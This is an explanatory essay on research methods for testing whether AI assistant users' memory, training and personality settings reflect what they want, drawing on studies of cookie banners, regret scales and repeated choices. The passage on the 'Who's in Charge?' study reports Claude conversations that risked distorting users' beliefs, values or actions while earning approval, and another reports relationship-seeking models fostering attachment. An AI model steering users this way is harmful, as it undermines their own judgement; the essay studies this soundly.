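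A study of the training setting would need to explain what the setting does before asking users what they want. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026), 14 percent of participants shown a training opt-out said they had used one in earlier emotional conversations with chatbots. The most common concern about this control was confusion over how training works. A user who thinks opting out deletes her chats may say she wants to opt out when she really wants them deleted.

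### Cheap answers and poor self-knowledge

Telling a researcher that you want more privacy takes no effort, and some of the wishes students expressed to Madejski and colleagues were evidently weak. The students said they would do nothing about 76 percent of the errors they had confirmed. They planned to act on 30 percent of the posts that were visible to the wrong people, but on only 15 percent of those hidden from people they wanted to reach.

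But doing nothing doesn't prove that a person is indifferent. The students had 18 errors each on average, and correcting them one by one would have been tedious. The researchers also recorded only what students said they would do, and saying that takes no more effort than stating the original wish. Switching off an assistant's memory takes much less work than correcting 18 errors, so effort alone is a weaker explanation when a user knows that memory is on, says she wants it off and leaves it on.

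People may also misjudge their own preferences. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 invented emails that a project manager might have to answer. The emails varied in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handle email at work each saw 15 pairs of emails and chose which one in each pair they would rather have AI help with. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

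Participants ranked urgency first, with an average rank of 2.06, just ahead of effort at 2.18. Yet urgency had a correlation of about zero with how strongly they preferred help with an email, while the correlation for effort was about 0.6. Urgency appeared in 20 percent of the reasons participants gave while choosing and in 66 percent of their reflections afterwards. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that a tight deadline sounds more professional than a wish to avoid effort.

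They also tried to predict the choices. Weights based on the participants' rankings were right 57.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.9 percent for equal weights and 61.3 percent for weights based on their choices. The differences are small, and the comparison is a little unfair to the participants because the ranking-based weights gave urgency 40 percent and effort 30 percent, although people had ranked the two almost equally.

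The study shows that people can be wrong about why they want help, but not that they are wrong about whether they want it. The choices were also hypothetical, because nobody had to send the emails. The finding matters most for settings where the user states a general rule, such as an instruction to offer a draft whenever a message is urgent. Lai and colleagues criticise settings pages where people have to specify when they want help. The finding matters less for a memory switch, because a user can know that she wants memory off without knowing why. Researchers should still be cautious about the reasons people give for a mismatch. For example, Nouwens and colleagues' participants blamed the design of the pop-ups, which is a credible explanation mainly because the experiment supports it.

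### Adding a real offer

Researchers can test stated wishes by offering to carry them out. Suppose a user says she wants memory off. The researchers tell her it is on and show her two equally prominent buttons, one to switch it off immediately and one to leave it on. If she switches it off, her wish was at least strong enough to act on. If she leaves it on, the researchers can ask whether she changed her mind, thought of something she would lose, or never cared much.

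In the invented example, 50 of the 200 users wanted the other value. Suppose 28 of them accept the offer to switch: 17 of the 22 with a mistaken belief, 6 of the 18 with a known mismatch, and 5 of the 10 who didn't know their setting. If only those 28 count as mismatched, the mismatch rate falls from 25 percent to 14 percent. More than half of the drop comes from the known mismatches, because 12 of those 18 users didn't want the change enough to press a button.

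There is some evidence that a button for changing the setting matters. Egelman, Oates and Krishnamurthi (2011), in *Oops, I Did it Again*, gave Facebook users realistic scenarios that called for privacy settings the site couldn't provide. Alerting participants to possible errors didn't help, but they made significantly fewer errors when the alert came with choices. Because they were working from scenarios, the experiment provides little evidence about how strong their own wishes were. It suggests, though, that a survey will underestimate how many people would accept a change if it only reports a mismatch and leaves them to find the settings page.

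A user who has just said she wants memory off may accept an offer to turn it off only to avoid seeming inconsistent, so her acceptance may not reflect what she wants. Researchers can test for this by making the offer to a random half of participants without first asking what they want. If far fewer people switch in that half than in the other, the question probably influenced the result. Everyone should get the offer, including users whose setting already matches their stated wish, because some of them may change it. Researchers should also put an accurate explanation beside the buttons, because users who misunderstand the setting may accept the offer and still not get what they want.

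## Reversal rates and regret

If 1,000 people start using an assistant with memory on and 40 of them turn it off within 30 days, the reversal rate for that period is 4 percent. A company can calculate this from its logs, so it doesn't have to rely on survey answers, which people can give with little thought. The rate is harder to interpret, because dissatisfied users often leave a setting alone and satisfied ones sometimes change it.

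### Who counts, and for how long

The 4 percent is a share of all users. Researchers can also calculate the rate among users who actively chose the setting, or among those who saw it again after signing up. The choice of group can change which of two designs looks better.

Suppose a company randomly assigns 1,000 new users to each of two designs. Design A turns memory on by default and puts the switch deep in the settings. Design B asks about memory at sign-up, with nothing preselected, and keeps the switch in the chat menu. These invented figures show how many people in each group reversed their setting in the first 30 days.

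| Group | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 20 of 1,000 (2%) | 40 of 1,000 (4%) |
| Users who chose actively | 8 of 100 (8%) | 36 of 900 (4%) |
| Users who saw the setting again | 20 of 50 (40%) | 40 of 400 (10%) |

Design A has the lower reversal rate among all users, mainly because only 50 of its users came across the switch again. Design B has the lower rate in the other two groups, but those comparisons are somewhat unfair to A. People who look through the settings often want to change something, so a 40 percent rate among them is unsurprising. The 100 people who chose actively under A must also have been unusually interested in memory, and they may differ from the 900 under B in other ways. Only the comparison among all users preserves the random assignment, but inertia distorts it the most.

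The reversal rate also depends on the time window. A one-day window would miss people who tire of the Cynical personality after a week, while a one-year window would include many whose circumstances have changed. Researchers can report the rate after a day, a week, a month and three months, which also shows whether users are still reversing their choices when the study ends. They need a rule for counting users who turn memory off on Monday and on again by Wednesday. They should also report separately how many people stop using the assistant, since someone who closes her account on day 5 can't reverse a setting on day 20.

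### Few reversals, many unhappy users

Suppose 300 of an assistant's 1,000 users would reject their current setting if they thought about it, but only 10 percent of users ever open the settings page. If those 300 are as likely to open it as everyone else, about 30 of them will see the option to change the setting. Even if all 30 change it, the reversal rate will be 3 percent, although 30 percent of users have a setting they would reject.

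Leaving aside reversals that happen for other reasons, the rate is the product of three shares:

reversal rate = share who would reject the setting × share of them who see it again × share of those who then change it

In the example, this is 0.30 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.03. An assistant with 3 percent of users unhappy would have the same reversal rate if all of them saw the switch and used it. Unhappy users probably visit the settings page more often than others, but even if a quarter of the 300 visited it, the rate would be only 7.5 percent.

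Research on cookie consent provides some evidence of this pattern. Habib, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Okay, whatever*, had 1,109 people shop on a mock website that used one of 12 consent designs, then asked which cookies they would prefer to allow. None of the designs let people refuse all cookies. Among participants who wanted to allow at least some, fewer than half had selected the option they preferred. Yet apart from making an initial choice, participants interacted with the cookie controls only 99 times in total, including clicks on a button for changing the choice later. The shopping task took about a minute and a half on average, so they had little time to reconsider, and many may not have thought about their preference until the survey.

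How a site lets people change their decisions also matters. In the version that Habib and colleagues considered best practice, a "Cookie Preferences" button stayed in the corner of every page, and 82 percent of participants said they would use it to change their decision. In a version without the button, the notice directed people to the cookie policy, and 45 percent said they would go there. When people who had seen the button were asked what they would do without it, 42 percent said they would give up or leave the website, and only 16 percent described another method that would work.

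Many websites make withdrawing consent difficult or impossible. Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, used an automated tool to examine popular websites, including 838 EU sites with a consent dialog. The tool found no way to withdraw consent on 358 of them and classed withdrawal as hard on another 275, leaving about a quarter with an easy route. But it classed withdrawal as hard whenever the first page of the dialog didn't mention that users could withdraw, even if withdrawing took a single click.

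Such obstacles can be a sign of manipulation, and they also keep the reversal rate low whatever users want. They probably matter less for AI assistants, where opting out of training takes about a minute by Engadget's estimate. The larger problem is likely that users have no reason to look at the setting again, especially the training setting, which doesn't visibly change the replies.

### Reversals that don't correct a mistake

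Some people reverse a setting because they were only trying it out. A user might pick the Cynical personality on Friday to amuse her friends and go back to Default on Monday, having got what she wanted both times. A design that makes changes easy to undo may have a higher reversal rate because people feel free to experiment.

Others reverse a setting because their needs have changed. Someone who lets Claude remember health topics during her pregnancy may turn this off a few months after the birth, though her earlier choice was right for her at the time. The product can change as well. If a memory feature used to store a short list of facts and now draws on every past chat, a user who turns it off after the update is rejecting something she never chose.

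Sometimes the company changes a user's setting, as when Anthropic turns users' custom styles into skills that are initially turned off. A log of only the setting's values would show a reversal for everyone affected, and a second one for each user who turned the skill back on. Logs therefore need to record whether the user or the company made each change, and which version of the product was running.

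Right after users change a setting, researchers can also ask them why. Users can presumably say whether they were just trying something out, even though they may be poor judges of the deeper reasons for their preferences, as Lai and colleagues found with AI writing help.

### Reminding a random group

A company can reduce the effect of inertia by showing some users the setting again. Suppose it picks 2,000 people who have had memory on for a month and sends a random half of them a message. The message says that memory is on, explains in a sentence what that means, and has equally prominent buttons for keeping it on and turning it off. A week later, researchers compare how many people in each half have turned memory off.

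If the inertia example is right, about 3 percent of users who got no message will have reversed their setting, compared with up to 30 percent of those who got one. The ordinary reversal rate misses the users who make up this difference. Experiments and product updates should cause about the same number of reversals in each group, so they should have little effect on the difference.

Some people will ignore the message. If 800 of the 1,000 answer and 240 turn memory off, that is 30 percent of those who answered but 24 percent of those who got the message. The true share of users who want memory off could be anywhere from 24 percent, if the other 200 all want to keep it, to 44 percent, if they all want it off. Researchers should use the 24 percent when comparing with the other group, because counting only people who answered would undo the random assignment. The company could get an answer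 from everyone by blocking the assistant until they responded, but then some would press whichever button got them back to work fastest.

The reminder also introduces bias. A user who has never worried about memory may wonder why the company is asking about it. In *The impact of doubt on the experience of regret*, Van de Calseyde, Zeelenberg and Evers found across several studies with a total of 2,268 participants that doubts arising after a decision intensify regret, because people blame themselves more for choosing poorly. A reminder that raises such doubts could therefore create some of the dissatisfaction researchers are trying to detect.

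To estimate this effect, the company could send a third group the same kind of message about something trivial, such as the shape of the chat window's corners. If 4 percent of them change that setting, the message itself may account for a few percentage points of the result for memory. This check won't detect a worry specific to memory, so researchers should also try several wordings and report the range of results. Asking the same users again can show how common random errors are, such as pressing the wrong button or giving an answer that would have been different on another day.

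### Regretting the result and regretting the choice

Regret is a user's later judgement that she should have chosen differently. Some people reverse a setting without regretting it, such as a user who tries the Cynical personality for a weekend and then switches back, while others regret a setting but never reverse it. For example, a Claude user who let Anthropic train on her chats and then typed in details of her illness may wish she had opted out. But opting out now won't undo training that has already happened, so she may see little point in it. Researchers need to measure regret separately from reversals to find people like her.

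Psychologists distinguish regret about how a decision turned out from regret about how one made it. *Regret on Choice of Colorectal Cancer Screening Modality Was Associated with Poorer Screening Compliance* uses this distinction to interpret its findings. Before the test results came in, the researchers asked people whether they regretted their choice of cancer test. Since the participants couldn't yet compare outcomes, those with regrets were more likely to be blaming themselves for how they had decided.

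Users who regret a training setting probably often regret how they chose it rather than the result, because they never see what happens to their chats. A user might say "I shouldn't have clicked that without reading it" even if she has no complaint about the result and might make the same choice again. With a personality setting, users see the result in every reply. A survey could ask users both whether they wish they had a different setting and whether they wish they had chosen more carefully. If many wish only that they had chosen more carefully, the sign-up screen may have rushed them, even though most of them like the setting they ended up with.

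Neither question fits a user whose carefully written style stopped working because Anthropic changed the feature. She is disappointed but has no reason to blame her own choice. The *Regret and disappointment scale (2008)* measures the two feelings with separate items, one on whether people wish they had chosen differently and another on whether they wish events beyond their control had gone differently.

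### Measuring regret with five statements

The best-known questionnaire on regret is the Decision Regret Scale, in which people rate how far they agree with five statements. Brehaut, O'Connor and colleagues (2003) tested it in *Validation of a Decision Regret Scale* on four groups of patients who had made different healthcare decisions. According to OHRI's *Decision Regret Scale* page, anyone may use the scale for free but may not alter it, except to add the specific condition or decision. The table shows the scale with a user's decision to leave memory on added.

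| Original statement | With the decision added | What it measures for a setting |
|---|---|---|
| It was the right decision | It was the right decision to leave memory on | Her overall verdict |
| I regret the choice that was made | I regret the choice that was made about memory | Regret by name, whatever its cause |
| I would go for the same choice if I had to do it over again | I would go for the same choice about memory if I had to do it over again | What she says she would do, which a real offer can check |
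| The choice did me a lot of harm | The choice about memory did me a lot of harm | Only the result, and few settings will do that much harm |
| The decision was a wise one | The decision to leave memory on was a wise one | Mostly how well she thinks she decided |

Each answer gets a number from 1 for "strongly agree" to 5 for "strongly disagree". Researchers reverse the numbers for the second and fourth statements, so that 5 always means the most regret, and then calculate:

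score = (average of the five answers − 1) × 25

Scores run from 0 to 100. Suppose a user agrees that leaving memory on was right, disagrees that she regrets it, strongly disagrees that it did her harm, and is neutral on the other two statements. Her numbers are 2, 2, 3, 1 and 3, which average 2.2, so her score is 30.

*Relationship between decision regret, anxiety, and depression in surrogate decision-makers*, a study of people who make decisions for patients with brain injuries, treats a score above 25 as high regret. By that standard, the user with memory on has high regret, although she thinks she made the right decision and denies regretting it. Someone who doesn't care about memory and answers "neither agree nor disagree" every time would score 50. Studies of settings should therefore compare average scores between groups instead of using this cut-off, and let people say they don't care.

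The scale also assumes that the user made a decision. Someone who has never seen the memory switch can't sensibly say whether her decision was wise, so researchers should first ask whether she remembers choosing. If she doesn't, they can explain the setting and ask whether she wishes it had been different.

Some evidence suggests that the scale works outside medicine. Diotaiuti, Valente and colleagues (2022), in *The use of the Decision Regret Scale in non-clinical contexts*, gave it to 2,534 Italian students who had imagined everyday choices, such as whether to watch a film or clean the house. The students' answers to the five statements were fairly consistent with one another, which suggests that the statements measure a single attitude. The average score in the main analysis was 73, which is surprisingly high for minor, imaginary choices. But the paper is inconsistent about whether a high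 number means agreement or disagreement. If the scores are reversed, the true average is about 27. The study is therefore better evidence that the statements measure one attitude than of how much people regret ordinary decisions.

### Regret after cookie dialogs

The most relevant experiment on regret and interface design involves cookies. In *Multiple Purposes, Multiple Problems* (Machuletz and Böhme, 2020), 150 computer science students in Austria and Germany had to answer a cookie dialog before searching for a flight on a mock website. The dialog had unticked boxes for statistics, comfort and personalisation. One group also saw a bright yellow button that accepted all three purposes, whichever boxes they had ticked. A control group saw only the boxes.

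With the yellow button, 54 percent of participants accepted all three purposes, compared with 23 percent in the control group. Participants who saw the yellow button were also less likely to remember correctly what they had accepted (74 percent, compared with 90 percent in the control group).

Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they regretted their choice of cookie settings, would change it if they could, and were satisfied with it (scored in reverse). Next, the researchers told them which purposes they had agreed to and asked them to rate the statements again. Average regret rose from 2.30 to 2.69 in the group with the yellow button, a statistically significant increase. The control group's rise from 2.23 to 2.39 was not significant. Machuletz and Böhme concluded that the misleading design had caused the regret.

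The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks, because a significant rise in one group and a non-significant rise in the other don't show that the two rises differ. According to the published figures, the difference between them is 0.23 points, with a standard error of about 0.17, so it could easily be due to chance. Regret after the reminder didn't differ significantly between the two groups either. A third group saw the yellow button with only one purpose to accept. Their regret rose by 0.15 points, about as much as in the control group, perhaps because one purpose left them less to be misled about.

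Within the first group, people who had clicked the yellow button had much higher regret after the reminder than those who hadn't (3.20 against about 2.1). This fits the idea that the button misled them, but people chose whether to click it, so other differences between those who did and those who didn't could also explain the gap.

The method would still be useful for AI settings. Asking about regret before and after a reminder separates the regret people already have from any that appears when they learn what they agreed to. If the control group's rise of 0.16 points was real, it roughly indicates how much regret a reminder can add without a misleading button.

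Regret can rise for reasons unrelated to deception. Machuletz and Böhme describe an earlier experiment, by Stefan Korff and Böhme, in which people chose privacy settings for a fictitious business network. Those offered more settings were less satisfied and regretted their choices more. Similarly, adding more personality options to ChatGPT could increase regret, even if each user found one she liked better than her old one. A regret score alone is therefore a poor basis for deciding which design serves users best.

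### When to ask

Regret can change over time, and *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* notes that some researchers recommend treating immediate and delayed regret separately. Diotaiuti and colleagues describe research finding that people tend to recall regrets about what they did when they think about the past week, but more often mention what they failed to do when they think about the past year. If the same is true of settings, an early survey will mostly detect regret among users who changed something, and regret among users who never got round to turning off training will appear only later. A comparison between people who kept a default and people who changed it could then give different results after a week than after a year.

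An Anthropic study suggests that early approval can also be misleading. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, a user might ask what to say to her partner and send Claude's answer word for word. Severe cases were rare, with a serious risk of distorted beliefs in about 1 in 1,300 conversations.

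In a separate sample of more than 500,000 exchanges that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion got a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had actually taken on Claude's value judgements or acted against their own values. Some people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them said the words weren't really theirs, or that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, approved more often than average.

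Sharma and colleagues compared different conversations and didn't ask anyone twice, so their results don't show that individual users changed their minds. The signs that a user had acted against her values often included expressions of regret, so low ratings in those conversations are hardly surprising. Anthropic also warns that people who give feedback may not be typical users. Because the study looked at conversations rather than settings, it can't show how users' approval of a memory setting changes over time.

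Still, it is a good reason not to rely on a satisfaction question at sign-up, when an assistant's memory hasn't yet brought up anything useful or embarrassing. Researchers could wait until the assistant has used stored memories in several chats, or until a user has spent a few weeks with its new personality, but there is no equivalent point for the training setting.

Waiting longer to ask about regret also won't reveal that a user misunderstands a setting. Someone who turned memory off because she thought this would stop OpenAI from training on her chats may be just as content a year later. To detect her mistake, researchers have to ask what she thinks the setting does. They can then ask whether she regrets her choice, both before and after correcting her.

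## Asking users again after a delay

A user who picked ChatGPT's Friendly personality in May could go through the same menu in June, with nothing on the screen to remind her what she picked. If she picks Friendly again, her first choice probably reflected more than a passing mood. This method, called delayed re-elicitation, can detect a change of mind even if the user doesn't regret her first choice. No known study has applied the whole method to an AI assistant's settings. The evidence comes from studies that used part of it or asked people to repeat other kinds of choices.

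### The protocol

A study of a memory switch could take five steps:

1. Explain briefly what on and off do, and ask users which they want. Let them answer that they have no preference.
2. Assign a random half of them to a control group, and ask that group again in the same session, after some unrelated questions.
3. Ask the other half again a month later, with the same explanation, the same options and the same context of use. If the first question came up during work, so should the second.
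4. Each time, preselect nothing, shuffle the order of the options, and hide both the current setting and any earlier answer.
5. Compare how many people in each half gave two different answers.

Hiding the earlier answer matters because a user who sees it may approve it even if she would have answered differently without seeing it. The current setting needs hiding for a similar reason. In experiments on choice blindness, people have defended choices they never made after someone presented those choices as theirs.

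The delay should be long enough for users to forget their first answer, but short enough that their lives and the product stay much the same. If the company changes what memory stores in the meantime, the second question is about a different option, even if the label on the switch hasn't changed.

### Errors that look like changes of mind

The control group is needed because people make mistakes when they answer. Suppose a user has a fixed preference but gives the wrong answer with probability e each time, perhaps because she misreads the question. Her two answers will differ if she errs exactly once, which has probability 2e(1 − e). If e is 0.1, 18 percent of users would seem to have changed their minds even if nobody had.

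Now suppose that 18 percent of the control group and 30 percent of the delayed group give two different answers. Let c be the share of users whose preference really changed during the month. Users whose preference stayed the same disagree with themselves 18 percent of the time. Users whose preference changed give different answers if they err neither time (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 82 percent. Therefore:

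observed disagreement = 0.18 × (1 − c) + 0.82 × c = 0.18 + 0.64c

Setting this equal to 0.30 gives c = 0.12 / 0.64, or about 19 percent. Simply subtracting 18 from 30 would give 12 percent, which is too low because errors also hide some of the real changes. Researchers don't need to know e, since the control group measures its effect directly:

c = (delayed disagreement − control disagreement) / (1 − 2 × control disagreement)

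With 500 people in each group, the estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so the true share could be anywhere from 12 to 26 percent.

Birnbaum and Bahra (2012), in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, used similar reasoning to study risky choices. When someone gave different answers to the same problem within one block of trials, they treated the difference as random error. They allowed the person's true preferences to change between blocks. A study of settings could follow their method more closely by asking everyone twice in each session, which would also show whether people make more errors in the second session.

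The correction assumes that there are two options, that users err equally often whichever they prefer, and that nobody's preference changes within the first session. It also assumes that errors are just as common a month later, and no more common among people who changed their minds than among others. The last assumption is that one error doesn't make another more or less likely. This one is the easiest to violate, because people in the control group may remember their first answer and repeat it even if it was a mistake. The unrelated questions in between are there to prevent this. If remembered answers cut the control group's disagreement from 18 to 10 percent, the formula would put the share of real changes at 25 percent instead of 19.

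Users who don't care about a setting can also give inconsistent answers. Suppose that nobody makes mistakes, but 36 percent of users don't care about memory and pick at random. Half of them will give two different answers, so the control group will again show 18 percent disagreement. The same calculation again gives 19 percent, but this is now a share of the 64 percent of users who do care, so only 12 percent of all users have changed their minds. Researchers can't tell the two cases apart from the data unless users can say that they have no preference.

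### How often people contradict themselves

The error rate depends on the question. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 choices, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Among the 404 participants who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks, an average of 6 to 20 percent of answers to a repeated choice differed from the person's usual answer, depending on the choice. If those differences were independent errors, any two of a person's answers to the same choice would disagree roughly 11 to 32 percent of the time.

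People were least consistent when each patient had several advantages over the other. Choosing an assistant's personality is probably similar, since warmth and brevity both appeal to users, while choosing an on/off setting with one obvious drawback is probably more like the easier cases. Researchers therefore can't assume that one setting's error rate applies to another, and need a control group for each setting they study.

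The closest evidence on AI comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use memory in which people compared pairs of replies. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called it much better, and 58.6 percent of the time (17 of 29 cases) when they had called it slightly better. Few people can have changed their views on memory in three days, so most of the disagreement was presumably error or near-indifference, though participants were not retested immediately to check this. Ten people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that researchers should ask how strongly users prefer an option and report weak preferences separately.

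### Four weeks with a warmer or colder assistant

Preferences for a personality may change more than preferences for a data setting, because the user experiences the personality in every reply. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tracked how people's ratings changed over four weeks of conversations with an AI model. They randomly assigned 2,028 UK adults to one of five versions of the model, which ranged from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences of their own and showed a personal interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues created the versions by adjusting the model's internal activity directly, so participants couldn't simply tell it to behave otherwise. Participants talked to their version for five to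 ten minutes every weekday, about either their emotional lives or UK politics.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Participants had come to find the relationship-seeking models less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more engaging, by about the same amount. They rated the two types about equally helpful throughout.

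Attachment, by contrast, grew over the month. Sadness at the end of each week's conversations averaged 6 points higher with the warm models. It increased for everyone, but faster with the warmer models, and most of the increase came in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used warm models also became more interested in seeking AI companionship, but their emotional and social health was no better at the end of the month than that of people who had used cold models.

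These results suggest that a choice made on the first day will exaggerate how engaging people find a warm personality later. But they don't suggest that most people would switch to a cold one, since the warm models were still ahead after four weeks and a moderately warm version was the most popular overall. They also show why the second question must offer the same options as the first. If researchers asked users in May which personality they wanted and in June which one they would miss, attachment could make their preferences look more stable than they were.

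Most importantly, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant a model personality, and participants never chose one themselves, either at the start or at the end. Random assignment lets the researchers attribute the changes to the model's personality, but it also means the participants differ from users who open a menu and select Friendly. Those users presumably like warmth more than average, and may tire of it more slowly.

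There is some evidence that choosing an AI affects how people rate its support. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute text conversation. Participants rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had chosen the AI. The drop from 11 points to 4 may therefore be a poor predictor of what happens among users who chose their assistant's personality.

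### Old choices about Facebook posts

Facebook users pick their own privacy settings, and many of those settings stay in place for years. For *Moving Beyond Set-It-And-Forget-It Privacy Settings on Social Media*, Mondal, Yılmaz and colleagues (2019) showed 78 users five randomly chosen posts of their own and asked who should be able to see each one from then on. Half the posts were more than 2.6 years old. Participants wanted to change the audience for 25.5 percent of the posts, and 65.3 percent of participants wanted to change at least one. They wanted a wider audience for 45 posts and a narrower one for 54, including 37 that they wanted to delete. One participant, for example, doubted that his fiancée would want to see a post about a trip with his ex.

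Mondal and colleagues departed from the protocol above by showing the current setting and listing "keep this setting" as the first option. As they acknowledge, this could have encouraged people to keep their settings, so 25.5 percent may be too low. But they had no control group, so some of the changes may have been errors. Participants rated 65 of the 99 changes as slightly important or not important at all. Changes they rated moderately or extremely important affected about 9 percent of the posts.

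The study also cannot show how many people changed their minds, because nobody recorded what they wanted when they posted. Some settings may have been wrong from the start, especially since Facebook's default changed several times. An earlier survey of 193 Facebook users, *Retrospective Privacy*, found that people were less willing to share older posts, and less willing still after events such as graduating or moving to a new town. This is consistent with preferences changing, though the survey also questioned each person only once. A study of AI settings should record users' first answers under good conditions so that later answers can be compared with them.

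What a setting covers can also change while the user leaves it alone. The typical participant with an account at least ten years old had less than a quarter as many Facebook friends in 2009 as in 2018, so "friends only" came to cover a much larger audience. Mondal and colleagues expected people to object to newer friends seeing old posts, but they found no significant difference between newer and older friends, so the change was apparently harmless in this case. An assistant's memory setting also covers more of the user's life every month it stays on, and users might mind that more. When researchers explain the setting a second time, they should therefore say what it covers now. They can then ask users who change their answer whether the larger store of memories was the reason.

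### An earlier screen can affect later answers

So far, the protocol assumes that the designs users saw earlier don't affect how they respond to a neutral screen. The best evidence against this comes from cookie banners. Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, ran an experiment with 3,947 people in France for the country's data protection authority. Participants visited three fictitious shopping websites, which they believed were real, to look up details such as a speaker's battery life. On the first two sites, each person saw one of six randomly assigned banners. On the third, everyone saw the same neutral banner, with identical buttons for accepting and declining all cookies.

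This table shows the share of people who declined or customised cookies instead of accepting them all.

| Banner on the first two sites | First site | Third site, neutral banner |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 17% | 19% |
| No decline button on the first page | 4% | 10% |
| Decline button highlighted | 34% | 30% |
| Buttons that mention being tracked | 47% | 36% |
| Traffic-light colours and warning symbols | 38% | 27% |

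The sixth banner highlighted the accept button and made no significant difference at either point, perhaps because people already accept out of habit. Half of those who accepted cookies gave habit as a reason.

On the third site, people who had seen no decline button and people who had read about tracking differed by 26 percentage points. Random assignment had made the groups alike at the start, and everyone saw the same final banner, so the earlier banners caused nearly all of the difference. People's answers on a neutral screen can therefore still depend heavily on what they saw before.

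Some of this influence may be legitimate. The buttons about tracking read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked", so anyone who hadn't known what cookies do learned something from them and had reason to act on it at the third site. The banner without a decline button gave no information about cookies and mainly got people used to clicking accept, so it is harder to argue that the 10 percent refusal rate reflects their considered views.

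The third banner also came within minutes of the first, since the whole experiment took about seven minutes on average. Bielova and colleagues therefore describe the lasting effects as an upper bound. After a month, a user would probably have lost any habit she picked up from two screens. But a user whose AI assistant has memory on by default would have lived with that setting for the whole month, which could affect her more than a banner would.

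Correcting for errors doesn't remove such an influence. If the first screen pushed a user towards allowing training, and the push still affects her a month later, she gives the same answer twice and counts as stable. To detect this, researchers can randomly assign users to different first screens and then ask everyone again on the same neutral screen. If the groups still differ after a month, at least some answers depend on the first screen. If their answers are similar, its influence has probably faded.

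### Getting used to a setting

People may also come to prefer whatever they have. In the experiments by Shi and colleagues, talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one again, even if they had originally asked for a human. In a 28-day study they ran with OpenAI, 981 people had short daily conversations with an AI. Participants' preferences shifted from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. A company could turn on a feature that users didn't ask for, wait a month, and report that most of them now want it.

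Someone who has never discussed her feelings with an AI may underestimate it, and five minutes of conversation could correct her. If so, her second answer is better informed than her first. But she may instead have got used to the AI, or lost the habit of calling a friend. She would choose the AI again in either case, so asking her again can't show which explanation is right.

Researchers could have each participant spend a month with memory on and a month with it off, in random order, and then ask which setting they want to keep. By then, everyone has had the chance to learn what both are like, and the groups differ only in the order. Suppose 60 percent choose memory on if they had it last, but only 45 percent if they had it first. The 15-point gap is the effect of having a setting more recently, and what people learned from trying both can't easily explain it. The assistant should have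 the same stored memories available to both groups at the end. Otherwise, people who had memory on last might keep it just to avoid starting again.

Even this test would miss lasting changes from having used the feature at all. If a month with a companionable assistant makes people want more companionship from AI, it will affect both groups, and their answers may agree. A third group that has never used the feature would help reveal such a change, but its members would know less about what they were choosing.

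### Whether the later answer should count

If a user has really changed her mind, researchers still have to decide which answer to compare with her setting. Keswani and colleagues ask whether an AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, some combination or neither, and they think it depends on why the person changed. Many of their participants, who were comparing kidney patients, took fewer facts about the patients into account as the sessions went on. Their choices would look the same whether they had worked out what mattered to them, in which case the later choices deserve more weight, or had grown tired of the task, in which case the earlier ones do.

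The later answer can be favoured because the user has more experience with the setting and will have to live with it from now on. This argument is usually convincing for a personality she has tried for a month, but it is weaker if the experience has impaired her judgement of that personality. A user who has become attached to a warm assistant knows more about its company than she did on the first day, but may find it harder to consider giving it up.

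Which answer matters more also depends on the purpose of the comparison. Suppose a user allowed training in March, after reading an accurate explanation, and in June decides that she doesn't want it. Her June answer should control what happens to the chats she types from then on. But her March answer seems more relevant to whether the company had her considered agreement to train on her March chats, and a later change of mind doesn't make that answer a mistake.

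Researchers can ask users who gave two different answers to explain the change, but only after recording both answers. If a user remembers the same facts each time and can't say why her answer changed, it is better to report her preference as unsettled than to pick whichever answer supports their argument.

### A change of mind or a change of context

Sometimes neither answer replaces the other because they apply to different situations. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 60 people adjust an AI's personality with eight sliders, for traits such as vibrancy, subservience and "serviceability" (roughly, helpfulness). In random order, each person got help with a stressful deadline, talked about a nightmare, and worked out how to lead a difficult team. They set all eight sliders before each conversation and could then change one after each exchange.

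People's final settings differed by task. For the nightmare, 58 percent wanted an assistant that was helpful, decent, engaging and profound. For the team project, 58 percent gave high scores only to helpfulness and decency. For the deadline, 47 percent wanted high scores on five traits, while 38 percent wanted little besides helpfulness. A user asked about a team project on Monday and a bad dream on Friday could easily give two different answers even if her underlying preferences hadn't changed.

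The study is limited evidence about lasting settings. Asking people to set the sliders again for every task may have encouraged them to vary their answers, and 15 of the 60 people said the sliders had little effect. The profiles also describe groups, so they don't show how many individuals wanted a different personality for each task. But helpfulness mattered in all three, which suggests that some traits suit a single account-wide setting better than others.

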